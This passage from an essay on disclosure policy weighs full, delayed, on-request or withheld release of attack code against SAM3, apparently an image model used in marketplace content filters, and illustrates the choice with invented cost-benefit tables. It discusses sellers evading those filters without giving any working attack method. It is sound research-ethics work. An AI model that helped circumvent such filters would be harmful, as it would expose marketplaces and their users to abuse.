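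### Full, delayed, on request or never

For each part, researchers have roughly four choices.

| | Who gets the material | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Everyone at once | Attackers save skill and time, and nobody can take the material back |
| Delayed release | Everyone, after a date or event | Outsiders can't check the results in the meantime |
| Access on request | People whom somebody approves | Approval takes work and may exclude the wrong people |
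| Permanent withholding | The team and anyone it chooses to help | Others must rebuild the material to check or use it |

Delaying the release of attack code helps only if products become less vulnerable in the meantime. The code will work just as well on old copies of SAM3 next year, but by then firms may have added human checks, or a more robust model may have replaced SAM3 in most new products. Researchers can therefore tie the release to one of these changes. They should also set a final date, so that a delay nobody reviews does not become permanent.

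Researchers can also release an attack in stages, as OpenAI released the different sizes of GPT-2. A team with an attack on SAM might publish the finding, the method and the evaluation code first, and the attack code six months later if nobody has reported misuse. A lack of reports would be weak evidence that no misuse had occurred, so the team could learn more by asking several firms that run filters whether they have changed their procedures.

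Access on request is often a good compromise, but it depends on who decides. A professor at a famous university will probably get the code the same day, while a student at a little-known college, an independent researcher or the only engineer at a small marketplace may get no reply. The engineer may need it most. At least one academic has already had to appeal after being refused access to SAM3 itself.

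Geography can make this worse. Lent and colleagues found that most of the research in their sample came from Asia, while most documents on AI governance come from the West. If a few Western institutions drew up the list of trusted applicants, they could easily leave out many of the people who do this research. Happe and Cito similarly say that AI companies create problems of fairness and policing when they restrict hacking capabilities to selected users.

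A university library or a conference would run a scheme for sharing the code with approved applicants better than the authors, who change jobs and stop answering email. It could publish its criteria, answer within two weeks, give reasons for a refusal and let applicants appeal. It could also accept evidence other than a university post, such as proof that the applicant runs SAM3 in a product. An approved applicant could still pass on the code, so the scheme would reduce the number of people who have it but wouldn't keep it secret.

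Never releasing the code does the most harm to science. If no one outside the team can run the attack, other researchers have to accept its scores or spend weeks rebuilding it, and groups with the least money and time will give up first. Lent and colleagues advise authors who withhold code to explain why in the paper. They also suggest asking whether the attack should be public at all if its code shouldn't be. That is a reasonable question for attacks on SAM, but publishing the attack without its code will often still be right, because firms can act on the finding without seeing the code.

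### One paper, two answers

Suppose a team finds a universal pattern for SAM3 that still works after a marketplace shrinks and compresses the picture. Neither of the SAM3 teams tested its pattern against compression, so this result would be new. The team also has attack code, evaluation code, and a tool that prepares listings for one named marketplace.

Most of the choices are straightforward. The team publishes the finding, the method and the evaluation code, and gives the pattern and the tool only to the marketplace.

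Whether to release the attack code is harder to decide. Releasing it would let more sellers evade filters, but it would also let more researchers look for safeguards, which would prevent some evasions. The table gives invented figures for the two years after publication, compared with publishing the paper without the attack code. The delayed release comes one year after publication, and nothing else changes during that year.

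| Choice | Evasions prevented | Evasions caused | Net prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 16 | 40 | −24 |
| Release after one year | 8 | 20 | −12 |
| Access on request | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Permanent withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On these figures, the team should offer access on request. Waiting a year only halves both the harm and the benefit of full release. But access on request is just slightly better than withholding the code, and that advantage depends on the scheme being fair. If slow replies and narrow criteria cut the evasions prevented from 10 to 3, the net figure falls to −2, and withholding the code would be better.

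If another group had already posted code for an equally strong attack that survives compression, releasing the new code would cause far fewer extra evasions, because sellers who can run a program would already have what they need. The release would still help researchers, who could compare the two attacks and test defences against both.

| Choice | Evasions prevented | Evasions caused | Net prevented |
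|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| Release after one year | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Access on request | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Permanent withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full release is now the best choice, although the new attack is just as powerful as before. The team therefore has to find out what attackers can already download, as well as how far its own attack lowers the score. A public attack counts as equally strong only if it is equally useful to a seller, so the AdvPCS code would count only if its patterns also survived compression. The team could test this before deciding.

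The answer can also change after publication. If the team restricts its code in January and another group posts an equivalent program in June, the restriction no longer protects many people but still inconveniences honest researchers. The team should then release the code but still withhold the tool made for the marketplace.
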